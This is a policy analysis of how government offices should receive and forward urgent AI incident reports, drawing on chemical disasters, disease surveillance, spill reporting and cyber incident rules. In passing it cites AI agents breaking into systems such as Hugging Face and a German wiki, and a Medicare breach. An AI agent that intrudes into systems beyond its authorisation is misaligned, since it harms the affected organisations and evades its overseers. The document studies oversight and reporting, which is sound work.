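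On the evening of April 17, 2013, the company's building caught fire. Volunteer firefighters went to put it out, and about 20 minutes after the first emergency call, roughly 30 tons of the fertilizer exploded. The blast killed 12 emergency responders and three members of the public, and injured more than 260 people. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the firefighters were worried about the site's ammonia tanks and didn't expect the ammonium nitrate to explode. The fire department had not planned or trained for a fire at the plant, and the published advice on fighting ammonium nitrate fires was limited and inconsistent.

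The company had far more ammonium nitrate than the amount that required it to notify the Department of Homeland Security, which ran a program to keep dangerous chemicals away from terrorists, but it had never filed the report. The Environmental Protection Agency knew about the site, but its accident prevention rules covered the ammonia and not the ammonium nitrate.

Filing the missing report might have brought an inspector to the plant, but it probably wouldn't have changed what the firefighters did that evening, because the department's program was about theft and sabotage. The firefighters needed someone to read the inventory and tell them to get everyone away from the building if it was burning. The state and the county had the facts, but neither did this. The summaries of internal risk that developers send to California every three months could easily sit with the state in the same way,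 without anyone turning them into instructions.

### Four requirements for an AI recipient

These cases suggest four things to check about any office that receives urgent AI disclosures:

- **Authority:** can it order someone to reduce the danger?
- **Technical skill:** can its staff tell what the report means and what others should do about it?
- **Staff on call:** will a qualified person read the report at 3 a.m. on a Sunday?
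- **A duty to respond or forward:** must it act within a fixed time, or pass the report to someone who can?

Of these powers and skills, authority is the one a first recipient can most easily do without. NASA has no authority over airports or airlines, but its alerts still get charts corrected. The NRC had plenty of authority at the time of the Three Mile Island accident, but it could not be reached for 35 minutes. An office that is staffed at night, has a few people who understand AI models and has a strict duty to forward disclosures would be a better first recipient than a powerful office that checks its inbox once a day.

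Neither of the main American candidates passes yet:

| | California's Office of Emergency Services under SB 53 | The Commerce Department's proposed AI office under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Can coordinate an emergency response, but can't give a developer orders about an incident | Strong, because the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model |
| Technical skill | Unproven for AI models | Undecided; the bill does not mention CAISI |
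| Staff on call | Has a warning center that works around the clock, but takes SB 53 reports through an online portal | Undecided; the bill funds the office only through fees |
| Duty to respond or forward | Must review developers' reports, but has no deadline and need not forward them | Same |

California could fix part of this cheaply by having the portal alert the warning center whenever a developer files a report. The duty officer would need a short list of AI specialists to call. Both offices need a deadline for forwarding reports, and an hour seems reasonable if the incident is still under way.

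Developers could send reports of near misses to a separate research body that promises not to pass their names to a regulator, on terms similar to those NASA offers pilots. Because there are so few frontier developers, removing names would protect a company less than it protects a pilot, so a legal ban on using the reports for enforcement would matter more. As in aviation, the ban should not cover incidents that have caused serious harm, or a company could escape a penalty by reporting the incident to the research body first.

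### What would show whether enforcement powers reduce AI reporting

Nobody knows yet whether AI companies report less to an office that can punish them. The earliest evidence may come from the EU, where researchers could compare reports from before and after the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic reported their agents' break-ins shortly before that date. The Commission has not said when it received OpenAI's report on the German wiki, so it is unclear whether that report came before or after.

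A simple count of reports would be misleading, because it could rise when models misbehave more or fall when companies stop looking for incidents. A better measure would be the share of incidents found by outsiders, such as victims or independent researchers, that the developer had already reported. If outsiders found 40 incidents and developers had already reported 30 of them, the reporting rate would be 75%. A fall to 50% after fines began would suggest that companies were withholding reports. Outsiders tend to find the most visible incidents, though, so the true rate would probably be lower both before and after the fines began.

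Inspectors with access to a company's security records could tell why its reported incidents had fallen. If the missing incidents were in the company's own log, it had found them but not reported them. If they appeared only in a fresh search of the raw data, the company had stopped looking. Lighter penalties or better protection for reporters might solve the first problem. Solving the second would require a rule that companies must search their records.

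The inspectors should also measure the time between a company's first internal record of an incident and its report to the government. This delay was at least 29 days in the Medicare case. Researchers could measure it again at the same companies once Australia's planned penalties for slow reporting are in force. With so few developers, one unusual incident could distort the average, so interviews with the engineers and lawyers who decided when to report might reveal more.

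## Do extra levels slow the response? Evidence from disease surveillance

An office that forwards AI warnings adds a step between the developer and whoever can act. Public health agencies have passed along disease reports in this way for decades. A doctor tells a local health department, which tells the state, which tells the national government. Researchers have timed many thousands of these reports, so the evidence on delay is much better for disease reports than for AI warnings.

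### One case of bird flu, from the hospital to the WHO

In October 2025, a resident of Grays Harbor County, Washington, who kept ducks and chickens, developed a fever and a cough. Four weeks later the patient died of H5N5, a type of bird flu never before found in a human. The dates below come from WHO's *Avian Influenza A(H5N5)* (2025) and from Kibiger, Oltean and colleagues' *Fatal Human Case of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza A(H5N5)*, which counts days from the first symptoms.

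| Date in 2025 | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| October 24 | 0 | Symptoms begin |
| November 9 | 16 | A third hospital finds influenza A |
| November 11 | 18 | A university laboratory identifies the H5 group of bird flu viruses; the local health authority learns of the case |
| November 13 | 20 | The state laboratory confirms H5 |
| November 14 | 21 | The university laboratory identifies H5N5; the state tells the public |
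| November 15 | 22 | The World Health Organization (WHO) receives notice |
| November 19 | 26 | The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national health agency, receives the sample |
| November 20 | 27 | CDC verifies H5N5 |

The WHO learned of the case 22 days after the first symptoms, and 18 of those days (82%) passed before any health authority knew about it. The patient's nasal swabs kept testing negative, and doctors found the virus only after they also took a sample from the lungs. The local authority heard on the same day the laboratory identified H5. Most of the delay in the Medicare warning also came before the first report.

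The WHO received notice four days before the sample reached CDC. If every level had tested the sample itself before passing on the news, the WHO would have waited until at least November 20. An AI office could likewise forward a report marked "unconfirmed" while its own specialists check it.

The four days it took for the news to get from the local authority to the WHO don't seem to have hurt anyone. The hospital moved the patient to an isolation room on the day the laboratory identified H5, and health officials nearby began tracking the people who had been exposed.

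### Which steps are compulsory

CDC's *How We Conduct Case Surveillance* divides the American part of the chain into case reporting and case notification. State laws require hospitals, doctors and laboratories to report certain diseases to their health department. State and local health departments then notify CDC voluntarily.

States also decide which diseases must be reported. According to CDC's *National Notifiable Diseases Surveillance System (NNDSS)*, some states don't require reports of valley fever, a fungal infection, so they send CDC no data on it. The 2019 version of the Washington Administrative Code's *Means of notification* required local health departments to notify the state of a new strain of flu immediately, by telephone or secure electronic message.

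If an event might threaten other countries, CDC assesses it and tells an operations center at the Department of Health and Human Services, which is responsible for notifying the WHO. A treaty requires WHO members to give this notice, though the US government no longer considers itself a member.

The voluntary step works at a very large scale. More than 3,000 agencies supply data on 120 diseases, and CDC receives nearly 3 million case reports a year, according to *Nationally Notifiable Diseases Surveillance System (NNDSS)*, a page from CSTE, the national association of state epidemiologists. State health departments have little to lose by telling CDC about a case of measles, and they get money and expert help from the agency. AI developers may be less willing to report without a law, since a developer reporting its own runaway agent has much more to lose.

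### The arithmetic of hand-offs

Suppose a developer reports to a city, the city reports to the state, and the state reports to the national government. Each hand-off takes 24 hours, and each sender fails to pass on one report in ten. These numbers are hypothetical. Reports would take 72 hours to reach the national government, and only about 73% would arrive (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729).

| Route | Time until the national government hears | Chance that it hears | Chance that at least one office hears |
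|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of three hand-offs | 72 hours | 73% | 90% |
| One direct report to the national government | 24 hours | 90% | 90% |
| Separate reports to all three at once | 24 hours | 90% | 99.9% |

Reporting directly to the national government is better than reporting up the chain if the national government has to act. If the city has to act, the chain causes no delay because the city hears first, whereas a direct report to the national government leaves the city waiting to be told. Simultaneous reports work well in both cases, provided that the reports fail independently.

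The chain can also improve without losing any levels. Removing two of the three hand-offs saves 48 hours, but keeping all three and making each office forward reports within an hour saves 69 hours. If every sender also expects an acknowledgment and retries once when none arrives, and each attempt has the same 90% chance of success, each hand-off works 99% of the time and the whole chain delivers 97% of reports. So the number of levels may matter less than how quickly and reliably each one forwards reports.

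### Electronic reports against paper

Studies of laboratory reporting test this idea fairly directly, because health departments replaced mail and fax with electronic messages while mostly keeping the same levels. A 1999 study by Paul Effler and colleagues compared the two methods at three commercial laboratories in Hawaii. Electronic reports arrived 3.8 days earlier on average. Adding them to the paper reports raised the number of known cases to 2.3 times the total from paper alone.

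*Automatic Electronic Laboratory-Based Reporting of Notifiable Infectious Diseases* (Panackal, Tsui and colleagues, 2002) found a similar gain in speed in Pennsylvania. Among reports of ten diseases from eight hospitals over most of 2000, electronic reports arrived a median of four days earlier than paper ones. The electronic system caught 74% of cases and the paper system 65%, but the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the difference could be chance. *Update on Progress in Electronic Reporting of Laboratory Results* records that the average reporting time in Kansas fell from 6.0 days by fax to 3.3 days electronically.

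The benefit of electronic reporting depends on the disease. CDC published an estimate that in Florida it would cut the time from first symptoms to notifying the county from 12 days to 7 for salmonella and from 10 to 6 for shigella, another gut infection. The time would stay at 4 days for meningococcal disease, which can kill within a day, presumably because doctors who suspect it already phone the county. A developer that calls the right person as soon as it sees something alarming would likewise gain little from a better online form.

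The newest systems send case reports automatically from patients' electronic health records. The Evaluation Center's *Evaluation of Electronic Case Reporting* (2026) compared these automatic reports with electronic laboratory reports on syphilis, gonorrhea and hepatitis C in Colorado and Utah over three months of 2025. At least half of the automatic reports arrived within minutes of the matching laboratory report. The evaluation also describes an earlier Florida study in which 98% of automatic reports arrived before the matching manual ones, typically by several days.

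Automatic reports can also stop without anyone noticing. *Automated Laboratory Reporting of Infectious Diseases in a Climate of Bioterrorism* found that in Hawaii, no electronic reports came in on almost 30% of the days when the paper system produced one, partly because technicians were still adjusting the software. In California, reports went missing because the county where a doctor diagnosed the patient didn't forward them to the patient's home county. The arithmetic applies to exactly this kind of failure, which a faster message from the laboratory would not have prevented.

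### Delays by disease and by state

Jajosky and Groseclose (2004), in *Evaluation of reporting timeliness of public health surveillance systems for infectious diseases*, used US records from 1999 to 2001 to measure how long reports of seven diseases took to reach CDC. The median delay from first symptoms ranged from 12 days for meningococcal disease to 40 days for whooping cough.

For most of these diseases, reports reached CDC too late to help with an outbreak spreading between states. How much delay is acceptable depends on how quickly the danger develops. A dangerous strain of E. coli takes about four days to make someone ill, but the median report took 17 days, and only 15% arrived within four. Hepatitis A takes about 30 days, and 62% of its reports arrived within that period.

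For meningococcal disease, the median delay from the laboratory result was two days in one state and 117 in another. Extra levels can't explain most of that gap, since no state has 50 times as many offices as another. Jajosky and Groseclose suggest possible causes such as staff shortages, computer downtime for maintenance and upgrades, extra checks and different ways of assigning dates. Some states also waited for a laboratory to confirm a case, although CDC had asked them to report suspected ones.

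These are rough measurements. The records didn't show when CDC received a report, so the researchers used the middle of the week to which the state had assigned it. They also had to leave out 26% of cases, and states sent their data only weekly. A daily or hourly system would presumably do much better today.

A deadline can help a lot, as the Netherlands shows. In 2008, under an old law, 51.3% of notifications arrived on time. By 2016–17, under a new law, 82.3% arrived within one working day, according to *Timeliness of infectious disease reporting, the Netherlands, 2003 to 2017*, though other improvements over those years may have contributed. Cases then had to be passed on to the national institute within one, three or seven days, depending on the disease, and 98.4% met that deadline. The extra level hardly ever made a report late, but it had more time than an AI emergency would allow.

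### The 7-1-7 target

Many health ministries now time each stage of an outbreak separately. Under the 7-1-7 target, they should detect an outbreak within seven days of its start, notify the responsible health authority within one day of detecting it, and complete seven early response actions within another seven days.

Two studies give the share of events that met each part of the 7-1-7 target. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* reviews selected past events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* covers every event in Thailand that met the national criteria for a health threat.

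| | Five countries, 2018–2022 | Thailand, January 2024–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 41 | 1,435 |
| Detected within 7 days | 54% | 85% |
| Notified within 1 day | 71% | 73% |
| Responded within 7 days | 49% | 83% |

In the five countries, response missed its time limit most often, closely followed by detection. In Thailand, notification was the weakest stage, partly because its limit was one day rather than seven. At least half of Thai notifications still took less than a day.

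A third study, *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics*, examined what went wrong in 134 events in Liberia. Officials named at least one obstacle to the response in 82% of events and to detection in 57%, but to notification in only 15%. So in most of the places studied, a faster route for reports would have solved the notification problem, which was the smallest of the three.

Thai officials were much quicker when the danger was obvious. For diseases that the government classes as dangerous, they met the notification target 95% of the time and the response target 99% of the time, but they detected only 71% of those events within a week. AI companies may well behave similarly, reporting a stolen model at once but waiting weeks to report an agent that did something strange on a website.

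Governments could use the same three time limits for AI incidents, measured in hours instead of days. In OpenAI's Medicare breach, detection took 54 days and notification another 29, so both would have missed their limits even if those were set in days.

### China's attempt to skip the middle levels

China is the best example of a country that tried to remove intermediate levels altogether. From the 1950s to the mid-1980s, counties mailed monthly totals to their city, which sent them to the province, which sent them to the health ministry. *Human Rabies in China, 1960-2014* reports that the whole process took 30 to 40 days. Computers arrived in the 1980s, but the data still went through every level.

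The SARS outbreak exposed the weaknesses of this system in late 2002. *Beyond pilotitis* notes that provinces needed the ministry's permission to announce an epidemic. The list of reportable diseases was also so narrow that local governments had no legal duty to report SARS, which looked like unusual pneumonia. California's SB 53 has a similar gap because a new kind of event may not fit any of its four definitions.

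In 2004, China started an online system through which hospitals report each patient directly to a national database. Doctors have two hours to report the most serious diseases and 24 hours for the rest, according to *Epidemiological features and trends in the mortality rates*. *Appraisal of China's Response to the Outbreak of COVID-19* reports that the government spent 730 million yuan on the system and that it covered 98% of health facilities at county level and above by 2014. Chinese officials have said the average time to report a case fell from five days to four hours.

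In December 2019, the system failed in Wuhan. Steven Lee Myers reported in *The New York Times* in March 2020 that hospitals had deferred to local health officials, who kept cases out of the national database. Officials in Beijing learned of the outbreak after someone leaked two internal documents online. According to WHO (2026), the organization first found reports of the cluster on December 31 in public sources, including a statement on the Wuhan health commission's website, and asked China for more information.

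The doctors could report directly to Beijing, and *Epidemiology of Imported Infectious Diseases, China, 2005–2016* explains that they must report emerging diseases as well as listed ones. But COVID-19 didn't have a name yet, so doctors had to decide whether a patient belonged in a special category for pneumonia of unknown cause, which gave local officials a chance to say that the patient didn't. A law that lets AI engineers report straight to a national office could fail in the same way if they still feel they need a manager's approval. Protecting employees who report without that approval would probably help more than a better reporting website.

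### The International Health Regulations

The International Health Regulations, a treaty that governments rewrote in 2005 after SARS, govern reports to the WHO. A country has 48 hours to assess an urgent event and another 24 to notify the WHO if the event might become an international emergency. The total is 72 hours, the same as in the illustrative chain.

A few diseases, including any new type of human flu, always require a notice. For other events, officials ask whether the effect on public health is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread to other countries, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. The event requires a notice if at least two answers are yes. These questions are a useful model for AI laws because officials can apply them to an event that nobody has seen before.

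Even clear rules leave some doubt about whether a deadline was met. The WHO says countries must report a laboratory-confirmed case of new flu within 24 hours. Washington's laboratory confirmed H5 on November 13, a date that King County's *First Human Case of Influenza A(H5N5) Virus Infection Confirmed in Washington State* (2025) also gives. The WHO received notice on November 15, which may have been late, depending on the exact times and on which confirmation starts the 24 hours. The Washington State Department of Health's *H5N5 Avian influenza confirmed in Grays Harbor County resident* (2025) told the public a day before the WHO received notice.

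The WHO may use unofficial reports, for example from journalists or doctors, without waiting for a government to notify it, and ask the country to verify them. The country must give at least an initial reply within 24 hours. If it refuses to cooperate and the danger is great enough, the WHO can share what it knows with other countries. The nuclear notification convention gives the IAEA no comparable power. An AI office should probably have a similar power to the WHO's, since outsiders were the first to reveal both the Hugging Face intrusion and the takeover of the German wiki.

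Governments approved amendments to the regulations in 2024, and these took effect for most countries in September 2025. The amendments created a higher level of alert, called a pandemic emergency, and required each country to name an authority responsible for carrying out the regulations. They did not change the 48-hour and 24-hour deadlines.

The US rejected the amendments. KFF's *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization* notes that President Trump's January 2025 order to leave the WHO also stated that the amendments would not bind the country. The US completed its withdrawal a year later, according to CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026).

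Lawyers dispute whether the US has left the WHO. According to Just Security, Congress had made payment of outstanding dues a condition of leaving, the US owed at least $133 million, and the treaty's official depository still listed the US as a party. The WHO's director-general argued that its constitution was deliberately written without a withdrawal clause. If the US has left, it probably no longer has a treaty duty to report a case like the one in Grays Harbor. Its relations with other governments on pandemics have not improved since. In October 2026, 153 countries backed a UN declaration on pandemics that the US, Israel and Argentina opposed, according to Arete News' *U.N. adopts pandemic declaration as global health divisions deepen* (2026).

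The administration plans to replace the WHO with direct arrangements between countries. The public health lawyer Lawrence Gostin told Fortune (2026) that more than a couple of dozen such agreements were unlikely. Connecting every pair of the WHO's 194 members directly would take 18,721 arrangements, while with a shared office each country needs only one. An extra level can therefore make a warning faster if the sender would otherwise have no one to contact.

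### What local authorities add

The national government usually can't follow up on a report itself. The case data that states send to CDC doesn't include names, so CDC couldn't phone a patient's relatives even if it had the staff. In Washington State, local health departments do get the patient's name, and they have to include it when they report a new strain of flu to the state.

After the H5N5 case, state and local officials identified about 135 people who might have caught the virus, 124 of them hospital workers. The officials texted most of these people daily about symptoms and phoned six of the relatives every week. Fifteen people with symptoms were tested, and all the results were negative. Officials also took samples from the ducks and a watering basin, and found the virus in both. If the hospital had told only CDC, CDC would have had to call the same local officials before any of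 this could start.

Local staff also filter out false alarms. In Utah, the Evaluation Center found that 74.5% of the automatic reports on its three diseases were real cases, so someone had to identify the other quarter as false alarms. Laboratory reports can be worse because they often lack the patient's symptoms, which makes more work for health departments, according to *Cloud Computing for Infectious Disease Surveillance and Control*. By 2014, California was receiving about 11,000 electronic laboratory reports a week. If a quarter of those had been false alarms, a national office would have had to filter out about 2,750 a week from one state.

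China kept its local investigators even after it built a system that sends disease data immediately to the national government. When the system's software detects an unusual rise in a disease, it sends a warning to the county, and epidemiologists there investigate, as *Hand, foot and mouth disease in China* describes. The national government still relies on people who know the local hospitals to interpret the data.

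Local officials who screen reports can end up blocking them, as happened in Wuhan. But officials can investigate a report without having the power to hold it back. If the hospital's report reaches the county and the capital at the same time, the county can add "false alarm, the patient has ordinary flu" an hour later. The false alarm takes up a little of the capital's attention, but suppressing a report can delay the response by weeks.

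### Why AI incidents are different

Disease surveillance has many levels partly because thousands of clinics and laboratories send in millions of reports, and no single office could know everyone who reports. Only a few companies train frontier AI models, so a national office could know the security chief at each one and take their calls directly. It has much less need for a state office to collect and sort reports first.

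Doctors also have settled definitions. A laboratory can determine within hours whether a sample contains an H5 virus, and two laboratories will usually agree. Nobody has a comparable test for "loss of control" of a model. AI reports will therefore contain more doubtful cases, and the people who sort them will need more skill.

The biggest difference between disease outbreaks and AI incidents is speed. Flu takes days to pass from one person to the next, so a four-day delay in reaching the WHO can be tolerable. OpenAI's agents did much of their damage at Hugging Face within 13 hours. A chain with three 24-hour hand-offs would have delivered its warning more than two days after those 13 hours, and even a single direct report would have been too late. Stolen weights are more like a disease, since a thief may need days or weeks to use them and the danger lasts for months.

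AI incidents also have no obvious counterpart to a local health department. The closest equivalent to the officials who texted 124 hospital workers is the security team at each company whose systems an agent might have entered, and those companies can be in any country. Sending a warning through the developer's city or county government would add a step without reaching the security teams that can contain the damage.

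## One report or several? Evidence from critical infrastructure

A developer that has to warn several bodies can send one report to an office that forwards it, or report to each body itself. American companies already do both. They report oil and chemical spills by calling a single federal number, but may have to report one cyberattack separately to several agencies.

### One number for every spill

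If a tank at a chemical plant in Ohio leaks more than a set amount, the person in charge must immediately call the National Response Center, which the Coast Guard has staffed day and night since 1974. The center writes up the report and sends it to a federal on-scene coordinator, who can direct the cleanup. The coordinator is an EPA official inland and a Coast Guard officer on the coast.

Someone who reports a spill to the National Response Center doesn't need to know which agency is responsible. One call satisfies most federal reporting requirements, according to the National Response Team's *National Response Center Analysis Report* (2005), a review by the agencies that plan for spills. The law requires the center to pass each report "expeditiously" to all appropriate government agencies, including the governor of any affected state. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act don't require whoever receives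 a report to forward it this way.

Agencies can choose in advance which incidents to hear about. *The National Response Center (NRC)* explains that a tribal government, for example, can sign up for emails about pipeline or railroad spills on its land.

In fiscal year 2004, the center wrote 33,909 reports and sent 226,681 notifications, almost seven per report. The review also lists 135,626 calls, but that looks like an estimate, because the call totals for the two previous years are exactly four times the number of written reports. By 2019, the volume had fallen to 25,760 reports, about 70 a day, according to HSToday.

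The single number covers only federal reporting. Most states have separate requirements, according to EPA's *How do federal and state agencies get notified of a chemical or oil spill*. The plant in Ohio would therefore also have to call state and county officials. These officials usually reach a spill first, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oil and Chemical Spills* (2023). State officials may hear about the same leak twice, because the center also notifies them. Vermont had opted out of these notices by 2005.

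### How well the forwarding works

The 2005 review surveyed the agencies that receive the center's reports, and people from 21 of them replied. Seventy percent were satisfied, 20% were generally satisfied and 10% were not satisfied. Some complained that callers waited a long time on hold, that the center sent several notices about one incident, and that it didn't update their contact details. The center also sometimes notified the wrong coordinator about incidents along the boundary between the EPA's territory and the Coast Guard's, which it fixed by notifying both coordinators.

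A survey of recipient agencies misses reports the agencies never knew existed. An investigation four years later found some of these reports. On Saturday, April 25, 2009, a man in Skyland, North Carolina, tried to report a well that was leaking water contaminated with an industrial solvent. He called the center at 2:18 p.m., reached a voicemail system and left a message. A minute later he left a second message on the same system after calling the EPA's regional emergency line, which forwarded weekend calls to the center.

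The center was running an exercise that day, using its backup site and a different phone system. Its staff did not listen to the messages until September, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Congressionally Requested Inquiry into EPA's Response to a Report of a Leaking Well* (2009). Other callers that afternoon had reported oil in a Houston ship channel and "several thousand tons" of a toxic chromium compound at a dump in Missouri. Phone contractors told investigators that the center's senior duty officer had warned the contractors around 2 p.m. that calls were going to voicemail. The inspector general concluded that staff knew about the problem and did not correct it.

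Skyland was lucky. The fire department patched the well that day, and the EPA's coordinator heard about it from a newspaper reporter. He arranged a permanent repair, which a contractor finished on Tuesday.

The investigators also found 12 older messages, the earliest from October 2006. FEMA's *National Response Center (NRC)* puts the usual volume at about 30,000 reports a year, so the center would have taken roughly 75,000 reports over the same period. The failure rate was low, at about one forgotten message per 6,000 reports, but the center didn't know about any of them, and one of the 12 could have been about a serious spill.

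### Dozens of cyber reporting rules

Cyber incident reporting developed without a single place to send reports. In 2023, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) counted 45 active federal requirements at 22 agencies, with seven more expected (IT Brew, *Cyber incident reporting requirements are way too complex, federal report finds*, 2023). Agencies were considering another five (Insurance Journal, 2023). Deadlines ranged from one hour to 60 days, and agencies wanted the information in different formats (Brown, Scott and Lerman, *DHS Calls for Critical Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting*, 2023). DHS recommended common definitions and deadlines, a model form and possibly a single web portal.

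The government has harmonized very little since then. *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found 48 regulations from 27 agencies that require companies to report cyber incidents. DHS counted requirements rather than regulations, so the two figures don't show that the total has risen. As of May 2026, DHS had not reported any progress on its eight recommendations. A forum in which regulators discussed common rules had been inactive since late 2024. The White House promised in March to streamline cyber regulation but had not published a plan by July. Starks (2026) reported in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish line* that another 72-hour reporting rule, for federal contractors, was close to completion in October.

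### What CIRCIA would change

Congress tried to bring some order to this in 2022 with the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). Companies covered by the law would report to CISA within 72 hours of when they reasonably believe a serious incident has occurred, and within 24 hours of paying a ransom.

CIRCIA also requires CISA to make each report available to the appropriate federal agencies within 24 hours of receiving it. An agency that receives a cyber incident report from a company must send it to CISA within the same time limit. These limits are much better than nothing, but they are slow for an emergency. If an electric utility took its full 72 hours to report and CISA took its full 24 to share the report, the Energy Department would not hear from CISA for four days.

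The law has an exception for companies that already report elsewhere. A bank wouldn't have to report to CISA if it had to give another federal agency substantially similar information within a similar timeframe. The exception applies only where CISA and the other agency have signed an agreement and set up a way to share the reports. CISA intends to explore this option with the financial sector, and Cybersecurity Dive notes that the draft rule envisions such agreements with other regulators.

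More than four years after Congress passed CIRCIA, companies still don't have to file reports under it because CISA hasn't issued a final rule. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024, missed the legal deadline of October 2025, and then missed its own targets of May and September 2026. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the rule went to the White House for review on October 1 and was still there on November 10.

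The final text of the rule is still secret, so companies can't yet check how well it fits with existing requirements. The law firm Wiley advised them in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026) to raise any remaining concerns about duplicate reports with the White House. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

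### A cyberattack on an electric utility

Suppose the rule has taken effect as proposed. At 2 a.m. on a Monday, intruders take over an Ohio utility's control room and cut power to 40,000 homes. They also break into the computers of a gas pipeline the utility owns, which the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) considers critical. Staff recognize the attack immediately, and the utility pays a ransom at noon on Tuesday. The utility is publicly traded, so it also has duties to investors.

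Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*, a consultant's analysis of the energy sector, identifies most of the reports such a company would owe.

| Recipient | Rule | Deadline | What it could do in the first hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Department | Form OE-417 | 3 a.m. Monday | Coordinate federal help with restoring power |
| The electricity industry's information-sharing center (E-ISAC) and CISA | Grid security standard CIP-008-6 | 3 a.m. Monday | Warn other utilities; advise on removing the intruders |
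| CISA | TSA's pipeline directive | 2 a.m. Tuesday | Warn other pipeline operators |
| CISA | CIRCIA, ransom payment | Noon Wednesday | Nothing, since the payment comes later |
| CISA | CIRCIA, incident | 2 a.m. Thursday | Little, if it already has the Monday report |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and investors | Public disclosure rule | Friday, if the company decides on Monday that the attack is material | Nothing |

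The deadlines are in a sensible order, since the recipients that can help most hear first. E-ISAC is probably the most useful in the first hours because the same intruders may be inside other utilities. But none of these recipients can restore power. The utility's crews would do that, working with the regional operator that balances the grid. No report in the table goes to the county, whose emergency manager could check on hospitals and on people who depend on medical equipment at home.

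CISA could receive four reports about this one attack. Some utilities already report to CISA under the grid standard, and CISA says it receives reports from companies meeting existing legal or contractual requirements. Mascellino's statement that only federal civilian agencies currently have to report incidents to CISA is therefore not quite right.

The electricity sector has also solved a small part of the problem. Utilities may use the Energy Department's form for their CIP-008-6 report, so the two reports due at 3 a.m. can be the same document.

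The form can't reconcile different reporting thresholds, however. E-ISAC and CISA received only 16 reports in the first four years of the current grid standard, and none described an incident serious enough to count as a "Reportable Cyber Security Incident". The Energy Department asks a different question and has a different threshold. A 2018 order to widen reporting was justified partly by an earlier gap between what utilities told the department and what they reported under the grid standards. An agency that sees only one set of reports may badly misjudge how often intruders attack the grid.

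### The costs of one desk and of many

Companies complain most about the time that parallel reports take. Several participants in GAO's industry panels said that reporting to multiple agencies left them less time to respond to incidents. That is plausible, but they represented industries that want fewer rules, and GAO didn't measure the hours. If each of the Ohio utility's six reports took three hours, they would take 18 hours in total. Only three are due in the first 24 hours, so about nine hours of that work would overlap with the emergency response. A large utility could manage that easily if a lawyer wrote the reports, but less easily if the engineer trying to remove the intruders had to help.

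Ampyx Cyber describes how financial companies on a GAO panel could have to report one incident to the credit union regulator within 72 hours, to CISA within 24 to 72 hours, and under SEC rules within four business days. Each rule also defines a reportable incident differently.

Reports to several agencies can also be inconsistent. At 3 a.m. on Monday, the utility might tell the Energy Department that 40,000 homes have lost power and the cause is unclear. By Thursday, it might tell CISA that the intruders had used a contractor's password for three weeks. Both accounts are honest, but an analyst who found them in separate databases could count two incidents. A single desk can make a similar mistake, as the spill center's duplicate notices show. Giving each incident a case number and filing updates under that number would help whether there is one report or several.

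A single desk is more vulnerable to a backlog, since every recipient waits while its staff catch up. DHS has already had difficulty reviewing cyber incident reports and sharing them with other agencies, according to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2024). The department's response was to hire people and update its technology. In September 2026, CISA still had hundreds of critical vacancies, though it was about to fill them, according to Geller's *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (2026). It's hard to be confident that an agency in that position could forward every CIRCIA report within 24 hours.

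Parallel reports are safer when one call goes unanswered, as in 2009, but a company can call only the bodies it knows about. The spill center notifies seven agencies about the average report, and a plant manager in Ohio probably wouldn't think to call them all during a leak. For most incidents, one office with a firm duty to forward reports therefore looks better than asking companies to work out who needs to know. In an emergency, a company should also call whoever can help immediately, even though some officials will hear about it twice.

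### A reporting system for AI incidents

Automatic forwarding has the best evidence behind it. The National Response Center has forwarded reports on a large scale for decades, under a legal duty that an AI law could copy in one sentence. The evidence covers volume and satisfaction, but not how quickly notices arrive or how many go to the wrong office.

Spills are also easier to forward than AI incidents because a spill has a location. The center can find the responsible coordinator on a map, though it had trouble at the boundaries. Stolen model weights have no useful location, so an AI desk would have to sort reports by what had happened, using a list that agencies had agreed on beforehand. For example, a report of an AI agent in a hospital's network might go to CISA and the health department. In doubtful cases, the desk could adopt the center's solution and notify both agencies that might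 be responsible.

The staff would not cost much. The center assumed that it took six people to keep one hotline position filled around the clock. But its funding arrangement caused problems. In 2005 the center charged other agencies for notifications, and some never signed an agreement to pay. It still sent notices to many of them, but without an agreement some had never specified which incidents concerned them, and they complained about irrelevant reports. The 2005 review recommended that Congress fund the center directly. An AI desk should also have its own budget, so that no agency has to pay for notifications.

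A common reporting form has some support. A single Energy Department form can satisfy two sets of rules, and DHS recommended a model form after studying dozens of requirements. Nobody seems to have measured how much time a common form saves. AI incidents would be a good place to start using one because the three state laws already define them almost identically.

The form should also work for CIRCIA reporting. As proposed, CISA's rule would cover most companies above small-business size in the critical infrastructure sectors, including information technology. A frontier developer might therefore have to report stolen weights within 72 hours to CISA and, if the FRONTIER Act passes, to the Commerce Department as well. CIRCIA's exception for substantially similar reports could let one report serve both agencies. But CISA needs to know how the intruders got in and which systems they reached,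 and the short report that the FRONTIER Act requires would probably have too little detail to qualify. Commerce could fix this by using its power under the bill to require more information.

The evidence for acknowledging receipt is less direct, because it comes from failures, such as the messages in Skyland and OpenAI's email to Services Australia, rather than from comparing desks that acknowledge reports with desks that don't. An automatic reply wouldn't have helped in either case, since it would only have confirmed that the message had arrived. The acknowledgment should come from a person who has read the report, and it should name the agencies that now have it. If a developer hears nothing within, say, 15 minutes, it should assume that nobody has read the report and call someone else.

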